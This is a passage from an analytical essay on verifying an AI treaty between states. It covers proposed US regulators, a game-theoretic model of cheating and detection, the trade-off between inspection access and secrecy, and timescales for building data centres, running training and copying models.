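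Three proposals in the US Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes all three, which are Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None had become law by early December 2026. Such a regulator could compare an outsider's claim about an American company with the company's own records. But it could not inspect a site in China, and Chinese officials would have little reason to accept its verdict on American sites.

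### Access and secrets

Governments also resist inspections because inspectors may learn too much. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, express the problem in a mathematical model of a state that may secretly build weapons and another that monitors it. If one ignores the cost of the weapons and the delay before any gains, the first state has no reason to cheat as long as:

[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G

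Here p is the chance that the secret effort succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the monitor detects it if it has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit of the agreement, which the cheater loses once the other state finds out, and G is the gain from success. In the model, the other state always learns of a success.

Suppose the gain is three times the benefit of the agreement. If the effort has a 20 per cent chance of success per period, the monitor must detect it at least 50 per cent of the time. If that chance rises to 30 per cent, the required detection rate rises to 86 per cent. Monitoring that is adequate for a slow weapons programme can therefore be far too weak for a faster one.

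Inspections make cheating easier to detect, but they can also show the inspecting state where to attack or how weak its rival is. An agreement is possible only if some level of access reveals cheating without giving away too much. Coe and Vaynman argue that no such level existed for Iraq. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers were able to limit large warships without inspections because they could count one another's ships through espionage.

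Outsiders seem to avoid this problem because they work without access. If satellite images and public documents raise the detection rate enough, states can agree on a limit without letting anyone in. The model exaggerates this advantage by assuming that monitors never raise false alarms.

But outsiders still expose secrets, and they do so publicly. For example, Cottier and Bye showed how far Huawei's Horinger campus lags behind the largest American site, the kind of weakness Khrushchev wanted to hide. A detailed map of substations and generators could also help an attacker. Governments can respond by restricting the sources, as China did with its databases.

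Daley argues that better analysis may even make agreement harder. A series of brief official reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival that combined them with satellite images, job advertisements and published papers might work out when the next model was due. A government that fears this will provide less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty in the rival country can then use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which makes the first government more afraid of spying.

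His partial remedy is to design official monitoring so that it reveals only whether a party has complied, and to let that party check what the monitors collected. He concedes that this cannot control what a rival infers from other sources. Published estimates are one such source. Gallagher likewise thinks some compliance information should stay confidential. But if outsiders gave their evidence only to a treaty body, other analysts could not catch their mistakes the way they did with the cotton mill at Hasakah.

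Outsiders probably do more good than harm by publishing findings about the largest sites. The United States and China can photograph each other's data centres with their own satellites, so a public estimate of a building's size reveals little new to either. Chip types and users' identities are more sensitive, so a treaty body would have a stronger case for keeping them confidential.

### Months to build, minutes to copy

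The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, because a state could turn the material into weapon parts in a few weeks. The time available to respond to a violation of an AI treaty would vary much more. The figures below use the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier.

| Activity | Time |
|---|---|
| Building a large data centre | 18–30 months |
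| Training run of 10²⁷ FLOP on 100,000 H100s | 9.5 months |
| DeepSeek's reported main training of V3, on 2,048 chips | 54 days |
| Training run of 10²⁷ FLOP on a million H100s | 29 days |
| Training run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 100,000 H100s | 7 hours |
| Copying a one-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit connection | 13 minutes |

Data centres take long enough to build for public findings to be useful. If an analyst noticed the foundations of an unregistered data centre a year before it opened, a treaty body would have time to question the owner, send inspectors and reach a decision. The 11 weeks that American officials took to correct the false alarm in the Kara Sea would fit within that year, but the four years between the exposure of Natanz and the sanctions would not. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so inspection methods might be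 out of date before a four-year case ended.

A training run on an existing cluster leaves much less time. The owner of a million H100s could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP and copy the model abroad within a month, and closing the data centre afterwards would not retrieve the copies. Daley therefore wants hardware that produces evidence during training, a rapid procedure for challenging a suspect run, and penalties agreed in advance.

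Satellite images and company filings rarely show when a training run begins, so outsiders cannot use them to provide timely evidence of one. An employee might report a run while it was still going, but the report would help only if someone had the authority to stop the run within days.
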